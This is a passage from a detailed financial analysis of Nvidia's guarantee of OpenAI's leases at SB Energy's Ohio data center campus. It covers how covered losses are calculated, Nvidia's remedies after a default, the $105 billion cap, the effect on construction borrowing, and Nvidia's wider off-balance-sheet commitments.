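The value of a new lease therefore depends on how the parties convert future rent into a sum today. The contract includes a discount rate, presumably for this purpose, but Nvidia redacted it. If the new tenant agreed to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years, those payments would be worth about $9.7 billion today at a discount rate of 6 percent, and Nvidia would owe $2.3 billion. At 10 percent, they would be worth about $7.6 billion, and Nvidia would owe $4.4 billion, almost twice as much.

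The covered loss also depends on when the default happens. If the guaranteed minimum value had fallen from $12 billion to $6 billion by the tenth year, a new lease worth $7 billion would leave no covered loss. Nvidia has not said how quickly the values fall. They might follow the landlord's loan balance, which often falls slowly at first, or decline in equal steps.

SB Energy would also have continuing costs while it looked for a new tenant. The company expects average income of about $2.4 billion a year per IT gigawatt, which works out to about $1.15 billion a year in rent for an average building. Nvidia would probably owe less than that for a year's delay, because it has agreed to cover only portions of the lease and power payments, but this payment would be added to any covered loss.

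The formula may also depend on SB Energy's profit. The contract defines in detail the landlord's equity (the money it puts in apart from borrowing) and the yearly return on that equity. Neither term appears in a legible clause outside the definitions. Lawyers rarely define terms they don't need, so a redacted clause probably uses them, perhaps to limit what the landlord can earn after a default or to share the gain from a good new lease.

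### Nvidia's choice of remedies

After a default, Nvidia has five options:

- **Assume the lease.** Nvidia, or another company that it names, becomes the tenant. Nvidia owes no covered loss but has to make other payments that it redacted.
- **Relet the building.** SB Energy must make commercially reasonable efforts to find a new tenant.
- **Sell it.** SB Energy puts the property on the market. The cash it receives counts as a recovery after it deducts its selling costs, up to a redacted percentage.
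- **Let the lease end.** The contract calls this the "Rejection Option". In US bankruptcy law, an insolvent company can reject a lease it no longer wants, which would leave SB Energy with an empty building and a claim for damages.
- **Wait.** Nvidia may put off the decision for up to a year after the verification period if it pays certain costs. It can pick any of the other four options during that year.

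Nvidia redacted nearly all the details of these options. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* describes a fixed order in which SB Energy tries first to relet at the same price and then to sell. The redacted terms may include such an order, but the unredacted text lets Nvidia go straight to a sale. SB Energy also appears to have some right to choose reletting, because the reletting terms apply if either company selects that option.

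Taking over the lease would make the most sense for Nvidia if OpenAI failed while other companies were still short of computing power. Nvidia could then bring in another customer and keep selling chips for the site. It has similar plans for other data centers. Its quarterly report lists $20 billion of commitments on data center leases that Nvidia signed itself and expects to reassign to other companies. Those leases have not started, so Nvidia has yet to show that it can reassign them.

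If too few companies wanted the space, Nvidia would probably prefer to wait. A year would give it time to look for a tenant without accepting the low price of a hurried sale. But it would have to pay throughout that year, and if the market worsened, it would owe a larger covered loss at the end.

Once Nvidia has paid the covered loss and any outstanding costs on a lease, SB Energy releases it from all further obligations on that lease. No legible clause gives Nvidia the building in return. In the example where nobody wants the space, Nvidia would pay SB Energy $12 billion, the full minimum value, and SB Energy would apparently still own an empty data center that it might rent out years later. Nvidia therefore has a strong reason to avoid that outcome.

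### Whether it covers the buildings or the rent

The Next Web compared the arrangement to a car lease and concluded that Nvidia had promised to support the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's debts. But Nvidia itself lists both a residual value commitment and defined portions of lease and power payments. Rooprai and Bautzer also reported both parts in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

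The contract supports Nvidia's description. Besides the covered loss, Nvidia can owe "Project Agreement Costs", amounts due under the lease. SB Energy may ask for them after a default, once the initial period has passed and the deposit and reserve account have run out. Nvidia redacted the list of costs but states in its quarterly report that the guarantees cover defined portions of lease and power payments. Even the covered loss involves more than a building, because the parties measure it against the value of a lease and include power and transmission costs.

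The Ohio lease also differs from a car lease at the end of the term. The guarantor of a car's residual value pays if the car is worth less than expected when the driver returns it, even if the driver never missed a payment. Nvidia pays only after a default. If OpenAI paid its rent in full for 20 years and the first building were worthless by 2048, SB Energy would bear the loss.

The Next Web was right that Nvidia has not promised to pay all of OpenAI's rent. At SB Energy's average expected income, the leases on 4.25 IT gigawatts would bring in about $208 billion over 20 years, nearly twice Nvidia's cap. A guarantor of the full rent could owe each missed payment until the end of the lease, minus whatever a new tenant paid. Nvidia instead makes up any shortfall below a set minimum value for each lease, after which its guarantee ends. It also guarantees some of the payments that fall due while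 the companies deal with a default, so "buildings, not rent" is too simple a description.

### How firm the $105 billion cap is

The $105 billion cap applies to all the current Ohio guarantees together. Each guarantee also has its own limit, set in the same missing schedule as the guaranteed minimum values. Nvidia could not owe the full $105 billion on one building, or before most of the nine phases had opened.

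State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that Nvidia had not said whether the cap applied before or after deducting money from reletting or a sale. The contract suggests that it applies after, because it limits Nvidia's liability for the covered loss, which is what remains once the parties have deducted those recoveries.

This could matter a great deal if the minimum values add up to more than the cap. If they totaled $130 billion and OpenAI defaulted on every lease, Nvidia would owe $105 billion whether SB Energy recovered nothing or $25 billion. If they totaled exactly $105 billion, a $25 billion recovery would reduce Nvidia's payment to $80 billion. The total is probably close to the cap, since one schedule sets both the values and the limits, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

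The limit on a single guarantee has exceptions. Nvidia may have to pay a redacted category of costs on top of it, certain payments toward continuing costs do not count toward it, and the redacted formula for the covered loss contains another exception. The $105 billion total looks firmer. The contract describes it as a cap on liability under all the guarantees, and in the August 17 filing Nvidia applied it to its total payment obligation. If both descriptions are complete, the extra costs could push one guarantee above its own limit but not the total above $105 billion.

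Money that SB Energy collects from OpenAI's parent or from insurance reduces Nvidia's limit by the same amount. If SB Energy collects the money after Nvidia has paid the covered loss, SB Energy must give it to Nvidia. In the example with a $5 billion payment, if SB Energy later recovered $1 billion from OpenAI's parent, Nvidia's loss would fall to $4 billion.

At SB Energy's average of nearly $20 billion per IT gigawatt, 4.25 IT gigawatts would cost about $84 billion to build, or $21 billion less than the cap. The cap also covers power and transmission costs, which may explain part of the difference. Transmission alone cannot explain all of it, because SB Energy expects to spend only $4.2 billion on transmission for the whole campus. The rest might reflect long-term electricity contracts, interest or higher building costs in Ohio than at the company's other sites.

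Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is little evidence of OpenAI's reliability in Ohio, where no building has opened and no rent is due. The most Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion in August to $118 billion, but the Ohio share was still $105 billion. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would remain selective about such financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

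### Nvidia's other rights at the site

SB Energy and OpenAI may not change the lease without Nvidia's written consent, and changes to the power and transmission agreements also require it. If changes are made without consent, Nvidia is not liable for the new terms and does not have to follow them if it takes over the lease. Without this protection, SB Energy and OpenAI could agree on a higher rent or a longer list of costs and leave Nvidia to cover the increase after a default.

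The guaranteed buildings must use Nvidia's computing equipment exclusively for at least 20 years from the start of each lease, with limited exceptions that Nvidia has not published. The rule applies to the premises, so it appears to bind a replacement tenant as well as OpenAI. Company statements describe Nvidia as the exclusive supplier for the whole campus, while The Next Web reports that the exclusivity covers only the first half. The published contract confirms exclusivity only for the leases that Nvidia guarantees.

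Nvidia may own some of the equipment inside the buildings. The contract lets it enter to inspect, repossess or sell its property, and the landlord gives up any claim to that property. These terms would be useful if Nvidia leased chips to OpenAI instead of selling them, although the contract does not require Nvidia to do so.

Any lender with a claim on a building must respect Nvidia's rights under the guarantee. If SB Energy failed to repay its loans and the lender took over the building, Nvidia could still choose a remedy after an OpenAI default.

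Nvidia cannot transfer its obligations to another company without the consent of the landlord, SB Energy. SB Energy can transfer the guarantee to a buyer along with the lease, or it can sell the building with its lease and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. If it keeps that right, the buyer must first give up in writing any claim to the payments, so that Nvidia cannot face two demands for the same loss.

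### OpenAI's duty to repay Nvidia

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for everything Nvidia pays under the guarantee. Universal Asset Owners and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* both report that this obligation appears in Nvidia's August 17 filing. The published guarantee also refers to a separate letter agreement between Nvidia and a company whose name is redacted, which may contain the reimbursement promise.

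The guarantee limits how Nvidia can recover what it pays. A company that pays another's debt can usually take over the creditor's claim, a right called subrogation. Nvidia has agreed to rank any such claim behind the landlord's rights and to seek repayment only from the tenant, which would already have failed to pay its rent, and the tenant's parent. If Nvidia received money through subrogation before SB Energy had received the full covered loss, it would have to pass the money on, so the landlord and its lenders come first.

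### How a guarantee ends

Each guarantee lasts for at most 20 years from the start of its lease. Nvidia's quarterly report refers to a 20-year lease term for each phase. Kirkland & Ellis, the landlord's law firm, also gives 20 years in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, as does Latham & Watkins (2026), which represented Nvidia. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* instead gave the length of OpenAI's lease as 10 years. The leases start between 2028 and 2030, so the guarantees would expire between 2048 and 2050.

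A guarantee can end earlier. The contract lists nine events, three of which Nvidia redacted entirely. Apart from the 20-year limit, the legible ones are:

- OpenAI ends the lease in a way the lease allows.
- SB Energy receives the full covered loss.
- OpenAI provides a bank guarantee, letter of credit or surety bond from a company with a sufficiently high credit rating.
- OpenAI's tenant company or its parent reaches a set credit rating.
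- A replacement tenant, or a company that guarantees its lease, reaches a set rating.

The first of these adds to SB Energy's completion risk. If SB Energy missed a construction milestone and OpenAI ended a lease because of it, SB Energy would lose both its tenant and Nvidia's guarantee, even if OpenAI could still pay.

Nvidia describes the credit rating that OpenAI needs only as "satisfactory". Investment grade is a natural guess, though the parties may have chosen a higher rating. The guarantee substitutes for a rating that OpenAI does not yet have. Once OpenAI had a suitable rating, lenders could rely on that instead.

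Under the unredacted text, the guarantee ends automatically when OpenAI reaches the required credit rating, and no provision restores it if OpenAI is later downgraded. If OpenAI reached the rating in 2031 and lost it in 2034, SB Energy could be left to collect more than a decade of rent from a weaker tenant without Nvidia's support. The redacted text may address this, for example by requiring OpenAI to hold the rating for a certain time. Investors who buy long-term bonds secured on the buildings would want to know whether it does.

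### The remaining capacity and the comparison with July

Nvidia has an option to support the rest of the campus in phases. The companies give the remaining capacity as 3.75 IT gigawatts or, rounded, 3.8. SB Energy cannot require Nvidia to guarantee these later buildings, but OpenAI has agreed to lease all 8 IT gigawatts. If Nvidia declines, SB Energy will have to finance almost half the campus on OpenAI's own credit or find another guarantor.

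The option also affects how much smaller the August deal is than the July proposal. The headline sums differ by $145 billion, but scaling the July figure from 8 to 4.25 IT gigawatts reduces it to about $133 billion, which narrows the gap to about $28 billion.

| | Amount | IT gigawatts covered | Amount per IT gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| July proposal | $250 billion | 8 | $31.3 billion |
| July proposal, scaled to the first part | $133 billion | 4.25 | $31.3 billion |
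| August contract | $105 billion | 4.25 | $24.7 billion |

On this calculation, about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction, or four-fifths, comes from covering only about half the site. The other $28 billion comes from promising less for each IT gigawatt. Applying the lower rate to the whole campus first and then reducing the capacity would attribute about $93 billion to the smaller coverage, which is still most of the reduction.

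All of this depends on press reports of the July figure, and those reports did not explain how the negotiators had reached it. The figure may have been a rough total rather than a legal cap. If it covered less than the full 8 IT gigawatts, the reduction per gigawatt was larger than the table shows.

The terms may have changed more than the amount guaranteed per gigawatt. The July proposal might have exposed Nvidia to losses on unfinished buildings. Under the August contract, SB Energy cannot collect a covered loss until the building is ready for service, so each dollar guaranteed probably carries less risk for Nvidia than it would have under the July proposal.

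Much of the reduction could also prove temporary. If Nvidia used its option and guaranteed the remaining capacity at the same rate, it would add about $93 billion, for a total of roughly $198 billion. The current $105 billion cap would not prevent this, because the contract allows the combined guaranteed minimum value to change when Nvidia adds more guarantees.

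## What the guarantee does to construction borrowing

SB Energy still has to raise the money to construct the Ohio buildings, mostly from lenders, because Nvidia's guarantee doesn't fund construction. But the guarantee can improve the terms lenders offer. Having a financially stronger company guarantee the rent can lower the interest rate, increase the amount a developer can borrow against the same rent, and attract lenders whose rules would otherwise exclude OpenAI as a tenant.

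### How a stronger credit changes a loan

Part of any interest rate pays the lender for the risk of default, so a guarantee can lower the rate. Some of the clearest evidence of the savings comes from loans for chips. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) compares two debts of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent on the fixed-rate part of a loan backed by Meta, while its ordinary bonds yielded about 10 percent.

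That gap of about four percentage points probably overstates the effect of Meta's support, because the ordinary bonds lack collateral as well as that support. Even with Meta's support, CoreWeave paid 0.9 points more than Meta pays on its own five-year bonds. Nishball and colleagues attribute the extra interest to the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver the project, which Meta's credit could not remove.

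Lenders limit how much a developer can borrow by setting a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which is a project's yearly income divided by its yearly loan payments. At a ratio of 1.5, income could fall by a third and still cover the payments. At 1.2, it could fall by only a sixth. Lenders accept a lower ratio when they trust whoever is paying. According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders want a ratio of at least 1.3 on chip loans that Nvidia supports, and they calculate it as though Nvidia's support were the project's only income.

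The third benefit is access to more lenders. Some investors buy only investment-grade debt, and the quality of the tenant and of any guarantee limits how high a project's debt can be rated, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that works on these deals. A well-written lease can bring a bond closer to that limit but cannot raise the limit. Nvidia is rated AA on S&P's scale, seven steps above the lowest investment-grade rating.

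Access matters in Ohio because SB Energy needs to borrow so much. In May 2026, one of its subsidiaries sold $999 million of notes to build a small data center in Austin, Texas. According to Milbank (2026), SB Energy's law firm on the sale, they were the company's first high-yield notes (debt rated below investment grade) and its largest project financing up to then. The Ohio buildings that Nvidia has guaranteed would cost about 84 times the $999 million borrowed for Austin. SB Energy might not be able to borrow that much from high-yield investors at any reasonable rate.

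### An illustrative loan

Suppose a landlord will receive $10 billion a year in rent, after running costs, for 20 years. This is close to what the first 4.25 IT gigawatts in Ohio would earn at SB Energy's average expected income. The interest rates and coverage ratios below are assumptions, since no lender has published terms for Ohio.

If the landlord repays the loan in equal yearly payments, with *r* as the interest rate, the largest possible loan is:

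Loan = (yearly rent ÷ coverage ratio) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−20) ÷ *r*

At a coverage ratio of 1.5, the landlord can spend $6.67 billion a year on loan payments. At 9 percent interest, each dollar of yearly payment supports $9.13 of debt, so the landlord can borrow about $61 billion. If a guarantee lowers the ratio to 1.2 and the rate to 6 percent, the yearly payment can rise to $8.33 billion, each dollar supports $11.47 of debt, and the loan grows to about $96 billion.

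| Interest rate | Coverage ratio | Years to repay | Largest loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 | 20 | $61 billion |
| 6% | 1.5 | 20 | $76 billion |
| 9% | 1.2 | 20 | $76 billion |
| 6% | 1.2 | 20 | $96 billion |
| 6% | 1.2 | 15 | $81 billion |

Lowering only the rate or only the ratio adds about $15 billion to the loan. On the best terms, cutting the repayment period to 15 years reduces the loan by about the same amount, which is why lenders and landlords care so much about the length of a lease. If the rent falls by 10 percent, so does the loan.

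A lower interest rate is still the most valuable of these terms to the landlord, because it also reduces the cost of a loan that stays the same size. On $61 billion, the yearly payment would fall from $6.7 billion at 9 percent to $5.3 billion at 6 percent, saving about $27 billion over 20 years. A lower coverage ratio lets the landlord borrow more, but it saves no money by itself and leaves less income to spare after debt payments.

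Six percent is probably a little low for Ohio. Nvidia paid 5.61 percent on its 20-year notes of June 2026, and SB Energy would have to pay more than Nvidia because the guarantee covers only part of what OpenAI owes. A developer in Nevada paid 6.5 percent on $4.6 billion of notes for a campus whose tenant is widely reported to be Nvidia, according to Doolpa's *Fleet Data Centers Closes $4.6B Senior Secured Notes* (2026). At 6.5 percent, the largest loan in the example would be about $92 billion.

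SB Energy is unlikely to borrow that much. At its average costs, buildings that earn $10 billion a year would take about $80 billion to build, and lenders usually limit a loan to a share of the property's cost or value. Nishball and colleagues give 70 to 80 percent as typical for chips. If lenders limited loans for the buildings to 80 percent of cost, SB Energy could borrow up to $64 billion, only slightly more than the $61 billion that the rent could support without a guarantee. Unless lenders valued the finished buildings well above their cost, the guarantee would help SB Energy more by making its loans cheaper and easier to find than by making them larger.

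### Completion risk at the Ohio site

All of this applies only after a building's lease begins and Nvidia's guarantee takes effect. Until then, SB Energy, SoftBank and the construction lenders bear the completion risk.

Clifford Chance sorts recent data center bonds by how closely their ratings follow the tenant's. Bonds end up as high-yield debt if a strong company's support is capped or starts only when the rent does. The Ohio guarantee has both features. A bond sold now to fund construction would therefore probably be rated below investment grade, despite Nvidia's AA rating, though one sold after the building opened could be rated higher. Clifford Chance advises developers to obtain the guarantee when the lease is signed and not to let it be deferred.

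Electricity is the largest threat to the schedule. The existing lines can supply most of the first 800 megawatts, but that is less than a fifth of the capacity Nvidia has guaranteed.

The gas plants are at an early stage. Portsmouth Gas DevCo has applied to Ohio's siting board to build a 1.77-gigawatt plant at the site, with hearings on December 10 and January 6, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In mid-November, a 5-gigawatt plant was still at the pre-application stage and the pipeline had no application on file. Since the campus needs 10 gigawatts of generation for 8 gigawatts of computing, the smaller plant could support about 1.4 gigawatts of computing. With the existing lines, that would be enough for roughly half the guaranteed capacity.

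AEP's high-voltage line is further along. The parties to that case filed a settlement on November 3, but its conditions include a study by PJM, the regional grid operator.

Because SB Energy does not expect to own the gas plants, its lenders would depend on a second project whose builder has no obligations to them, and they could not take over that project if it stalled. Kohli and colleagues warn that such outside delays can give a tenant the right to end its lease even when the contractors are experienced. People who spoke to Rooprai and Bautzer in August saw little risk of delay from local opposition because the state supports the project, but the data center would still need power from the plants.

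Another difficulty is that SB Energy has not yet completed a data center. Its prospectus warns that there is "no assurance" it will finish any project on time "or at all", Latitude Media reports, though companies put warnings like this in every prospectus. Nvidia's guarantee also does not improve rating agencies' assessment of SB Energy as the company that will run the data center, which they make separately from their assessment of the tenant. Clifford Chance notes that a poor assessment of the operator can hold down a bond's rating however good the lease is.

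A delay would cost SB Energy money even if OpenAI kept the lease. An average Ohio building would cost about $9.3 billion at SB Energy's average cost. If SB Energy borrowed 80 percent of that at 9 percent, a year's delay on a nearly finished building would add about $670 million in interest, and the company would go without about $1.15 billion in rent. OpenAI could instead end the lease over a missed milestone, which would also end Nvidia's guarantee. Clifford Chance recommends that any right to end a lease early come with a fee large enough to repay the outstanding debt, but it is not public whether OpenAI would owe such a fee in Ohio.

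SB Energy can also end the leases if the credit support they require is not in place by the deadlines, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This would spare it from building for OpenAI without the promised backing, but a lender who had already paid for foundations would be left with a site and no tenant.

### Why a later guarantee still helps a construction lender

A construction lender expects the landlord to refinance when the building opens. The guarantee will be in force by then, so it can protect the construction lender indirectly by making the new long-term debt easier to get.

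If the construction lender advances 80 percent of the average Ohio building's $9.3 billion cost, the loan is $7.4 billion. The building will earn about $1.15 billion a year once it opens.

- Without the guarantee, at 9 percent and a coverage ratio of 1.5, that rent supports a new loan of about $7 billion. This would not fully repay the construction loan, even before counting the interest that built up during construction.
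- With the guarantee, at 6 percent and a ratio of 1.2, the rent supports about $11 billion. Long-term lenders might not offer all of that, but they would have ample room to refinance $7.4 billion.

The guarantee lets the construction lender worry less about OpenAI's finances in 2029 and concentrate on whether SB Energy will finish the building. Construction lenders are used to judging this narrower risk. They can inspect the site, hold back money until each stage is complete, and ask SoftBank to promise to pay for overruns. Such a promise would be worth less now than in the summer because SoftBank's credit has weakened.

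The lender also has to trust that Nvidia's credit will still be good when the building opens. Nvidia's rating would have to fall eight steps to lose investment-grade status, which seems unlikely by 2030, but a fall of two or three steps would raise the cost of the refinancing.

Lenders who have signed confidentiality agreements can presumably read the redacted terms on what happens if OpenAI defaults during construction, and those terms may affect how much they would lend.

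### What partial coverage and the cap mean for lenders

Lenders financing the 3.75 IT gigawatts that Nvidia has not guaranteed would have to rely on OpenAI's credit. The rent on those buildings would support about $56 billion of debt at 9 percent and a coverage ratio of 1.5, but the buildings would cost about $74 billion to build. SB Energy would need about $18 billion from shareholders to cover the difference, assuming lenders would finance the buildings on OpenAI's credit at all. By the time construction starts, OpenAI may have a better rating or Nvidia may have extended its guarantee. For now, a careful lender would want each building financed separately, so that trouble at an unguaranteed building could not draw money away from a guaranteed one.

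The $105 billion cap exceeds the $84 billion that the guaranteed buildings would cost, but a lender to one building depends on that building's own guarantee. The minimum value of that guarantee declines over time on an unpublished schedule.

A loan repaid in equal yearly payments shrinks slowly at first, because interest takes up most of the early payments. In the example, the borrower would still owe about $61 billion of the $96 billion loan after ten years. If the guaranteed minimum value also started at $96 billion but fell by the same amount every year, it would be $48 billion by then. A default in that year could leave lenders with more than $13 billion that neither Nvidia nor a new tenant was certain to repay. If the minimum value instead followed the loan balance, there would be no gap. Lenders will want to match the two schedules before they agree on the size of a loan.

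If SB Energy found a new tenant after a default, the lenders could use Nvidia's payment to reduce the loan, but they would depend on the new tenant for the rest because Nvidia's guarantee of the original lease would have ended. For this reason, Clifford Chance advises landlords not to release a guarantor unless the incoming tenant meets set financial requirements. The Ohio contract includes a rating test for a replacement tenant, but Nvidia withheld the required rating.

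A lender could reasonably treat Nvidia's guarantee as strong protection against losing most of its money but weaker protection against a missed payment, because SB Energy must use up its reserves before it can ask Nvidia to cover continuing costs. Lenders may therefore ask for a larger reserve or a coverage ratio between 1.2 and 1.5.

### How the Ohio project is being funded

On the day of the August announcement, people familiar with the plans told Rooprai and Bautzer that the companies had not yet decided how to structure the financing. Equity would come first and might include the proceeds of SB Energy's stock market listing and a direct investment by SoftBank. Once the companies had agreed on the amount of equity, SB Energy would probably take out project finance loans and might also sell bonds to the public. Lenders generally want this order because shareholders' money absorbs the first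 losses.

By early December 2026, no loan, bond or credit rating for the Ohio buildings had become public, and SB Energy had not sold shares to the public.

| Source | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy's unrestricted cash | $1 billion | Held at the end of September |
| Nvidia's advance payment for shares | $1.5 billion | Paid; some may be in the cash above |
| Nvidia's second share purchase | $1.5 billion | Depends on the listing |
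| Public share sale | $5 billion to $7 billion, reportedly | Filed but not completed |
| Direct investment by SoftBank | Not announced | Possible, according to August reports |
| Loans and bonds for Ohio | None reported | Expected after the equity |

If lenders covered 80 percent of the cost of the guaranteed buildings, SB Energy would need about $17 billion of equity for the rest. The sources in the table with known amounts would provide at most $11 billion, and none of it is reserved for Ohio. Nvidia described its first $1.5 billion as support for SB Energy's growth and its commitments to the local community. In its filing, SB Energy assigns both of Nvidia's payments to general corporate purposes, according to Quartr. SB Energy also has to finish its data centers in Texas.

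SB Energy can raise the money one building at a time. The equity for an average building would be a little under $2 billion. Nvidia's first payment might cover much of that, but SB Energy has other bills. At the end of September, $1.2 billion of its $4.6 billion of debt was due within a year, which was more than its unrestricted cash. It plans to refinance some of that debt. Under the draft terms with Pike County, it would also pay the county and local schools $120 million between the signing of a final agreement and September 2029, whether or not any building was operating.

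SB Energy raised more than $1.8 billion in equity from SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares Management in the year to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). But the company expects to spend $176 billion over about six years on all its contracted projects, or roughly $29 billion a year. Without borrowing, even a $7 billion share sale would cover less than three months of spending at that average rate.

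The market for such a sale has worsened. When SB Energy filed on September 1, BNN Bloomberg described "surging investor appetite" for AI infrastructure. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, and the company has considered delaying the sale, according to The Information. A lower share price would force SB Energy's owners to give up more of the company to raise the same money. Lower AI share prices would also make it harder for SoftBank to make up any shortfall, because so much of its wealth is in AI companies.

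The guarantee does not protect SB Energy from any of this. Lenders will still want shareholders' money in the project before they commit their own. If SB Energy waits too long for a better price, it could also lose Nvidia's purchase of the second $1.5 billion of shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia's agreement ends if that purchase has not closed by May 15, 2027.

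## What Nvidia could lose and what it gains

Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months that ended on October 25, 2026. At that rate, it could pay the whole $105 billion with about five months of profit. But the guarantees start between 2028 and 2030 and may last until 2050, and OpenAI is most likely to default in years when Nvidia is earning much less.

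### The cap and Nvidia's finances

| Measure | Amount | The $105 billion cap as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Net income, quarter to October 2026 | $65.3 billion | 161% |
| Cash from operations, six months to July 2026 | $74.4 billion | 141% |
| Cash and marketable debt securities, July 2026 | $56.6 billion | 186% |
| Shareholders' equity, July 2026 | $229.0 billion | 46% |

Cash from operations is a better guide than profit to what Nvidia could pay. Nvidia's profit in the six months to July was $118 billion, but this included $23.7 billion of gains on shares in other companies, most of which it had not sold. Customers also owed Nvidia $24.6 billion more at the end of the period than at the start. In its quarterly report for July, Nvidia (2026) attributes the increase to longer payment terms for some large customers with investment-grade ratings. Nvidia's operations generated about $70 billion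 after spending on property and equipment, so the cap equals roughly nine months of that cash.

Nvidia could also use money that it now returns to shareholders. It spent $28.1 billion on buybacks and dividends in the quarter to October, and it can suspend the buybacks at any time. At that rate, less than a year of payments would cover the cap. Nvidia's shares in other companies would help less in an emergency, because temporary restrictions prevented it from selling most of its publicly traded holdings in July.

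Even a severe slump would probably leave Nvidia able to pay. Its operating income was $77.5 billion in the quarter to October, or $310 billion a year at that rate. If that fell by two-thirds, Nvidia would still earn about $103 billion a year, roughly equal to the cap. A rating agency that counted the whole cap as debt would add it to the $33.4 billion Nvidia owed in July, making about $138 billion. Nvidia would earn that much operating income in less than two quarters at the October rate, but would need more than a year if its income fell by two-thirds.

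### How the guarantees grew

Nvidia had guaranteed almost nothing a year before the Ohio deal.

| Date | Most that Nvidia could owe | What the guarantees covered |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $860 million | One lease |
| January 2026 | $3.5 billion | Leases for AI cloud companies |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | The same group |
| August 2026 | $108.5 billion | The same group and Ohio |
| October 25, 2026 | $118 billion | Ohio and a larger group of others |

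The August increase was about 31-fold and surprised some analysts. According to State of AI, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley told clients six days before the announcement that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was mostly limited to guarantees for a couple of smaller neoclouds.

The earlier guarantees were also safer because they cover leases of five to seven years, compared with 20 years for the Ohio leases, and because the cloud companies placed $712 million in escrow to absorb part of any loss. The size of OpenAI's deposit is not public.

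The Ohio cap stayed at $105 billion in the autumn, so all of the $9.5 billion increase that International Business Times reports came from other guarantees, which rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter. Part of the increase may be for a data center that Nscale, a cloud company, planned for Anthropic. EconoTimes had earlier reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit support for the data center.

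### How Nvidia accounts for them

Nvidia treats its guarantees for AI cloud companies as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether a borrower pays. Each quarter it estimates what the guarantees are worth and records any change as a gain or loss. So far, it has described their value as insignificant.

The Ohio contract came three weeks after the July quarter ended, so it was not on that quarter's balance sheet. Nvidia described the Ohio guarantees in the notes to its July accounts but did not say how it would account for them. State of AI doubted that Nvidia could treat a $105 billion commitment as insignificant, as it had treated smaller commitments.

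If Nvidia classified the Ohio guarantees as credit derivatives, its profits would rise and fall with OpenAI's creditworthiness. For example, if weak results at OpenAI raised the estimated cost of the guarantees from $5 billion to $10 billion, Nvidia would record a $5 billion loss that quarter, even if OpenAI had paid all its rent. Under the ordinary US rules for guarantees, Nvidia would instead record a liability at the start and reduce it as the risk passed, with a separate allowance for expected credit losses.

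Under either method, the balance sheet would show an estimate of the guarantees' likely cost, which could be far below $105 billion. Investors would need to check the notes to the financial statements for the maximum Nvidia could have to pay.

### Commitments that are not guarantees

The amounts in Nvidia's July quarterly report add up to about $530 billion. Only a fifth of that total is guarantees, but some press accounts give a much larger figure. 卜's Chinese-language article *英伟达表外承诺飙升至5300亿美元* reports $530 billion of "off-balance-sheet guarantees", citing an analysis of the quarterly report by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

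| Commitment, July and August 2026 | Amount | When Nvidia would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Components and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion | As it buys from suppliers |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | $108.5 billion | After a customer defaults |
| Cloud services and data centers for its own use | $54 billion | Over the life of each contract |
| Computing capacity at AI cloud companies | $36 billion | If nobody else buys the capacity |
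| Investments in other companies | $25 billion | If the agreed conditions are met |
| Leases it expects to pass to other companies | $20 billion | Until another company takes over |
| Its own equipment and buildings | $8 billion | As it builds |

More than half of the total is for memory, manufacturing and other supplies for Nvidia's products. Nvidia would receive these supplies in return for its money, but it might be left with parts it could not use if demand fell. By November, its total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

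The $36 billion for AI cloud companies is closest in purpose to the guarantees. These companies buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent the computing capacity, typically for six years. If a cloud company finds a customer willing to pay more, it can sell the capacity to that customer instead. Nvidia's commitment then falls, and it may receive part of the revenue. Otherwise, Nvidia has to pay for capacity it may not need. It could therefore lose money on these agreements in a slump even if all its customers stayed solvent, whereas it pays under the Ohio guarantees only after a default.

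Nvidia's current supply commitments barely overlap in time with the Ohio guarantees. About $267 billion of the $279 billion in commitments falls due by January 2029, around when the first Ohio building is expected to be finished. Nvidia will probably have made new commitments to suppliers by then, but it can decide on those after seeing how OpenAI's business develops.

SemiAnalysis reportedly thinks Nvidia could support more than $1 trillion of commitments as its earnings grow. It expects Nvidia to earn $450 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. It also asks whether Nvidia could meet all its commitments in a downturn. The earnings forecast offers little reassurance, because a downturn would reduce those earnings.

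### Why the cap is not the expected loss

To lose the full $105 billion, Nvidia would need OpenAI to default on all nine leases near the time when the guaranteed values were highest, and SB Energy would have to recover almost nothing from new tenants. The expected loss takes account of how likely a default is and what the buildings would still earn:

Expected loss = probability of default × shortfall after reletting

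If OpenAI defaults on all nine leases when their guaranteed minimum values total $105 billion, and new leases are worth half that amount, the shortfall is $52.5 billion. With a 25 percent chance of such a default, the expected loss is $13.1 billion. The table shows the results under other assumptions about default and reletting.

| Chance of default | New leases cover 80% | New leases cover 50% | New leases cover 20% |
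|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.1 billion | $5.3 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 25% | $5.3 billion | $13.1 billion | $21.0 billion |
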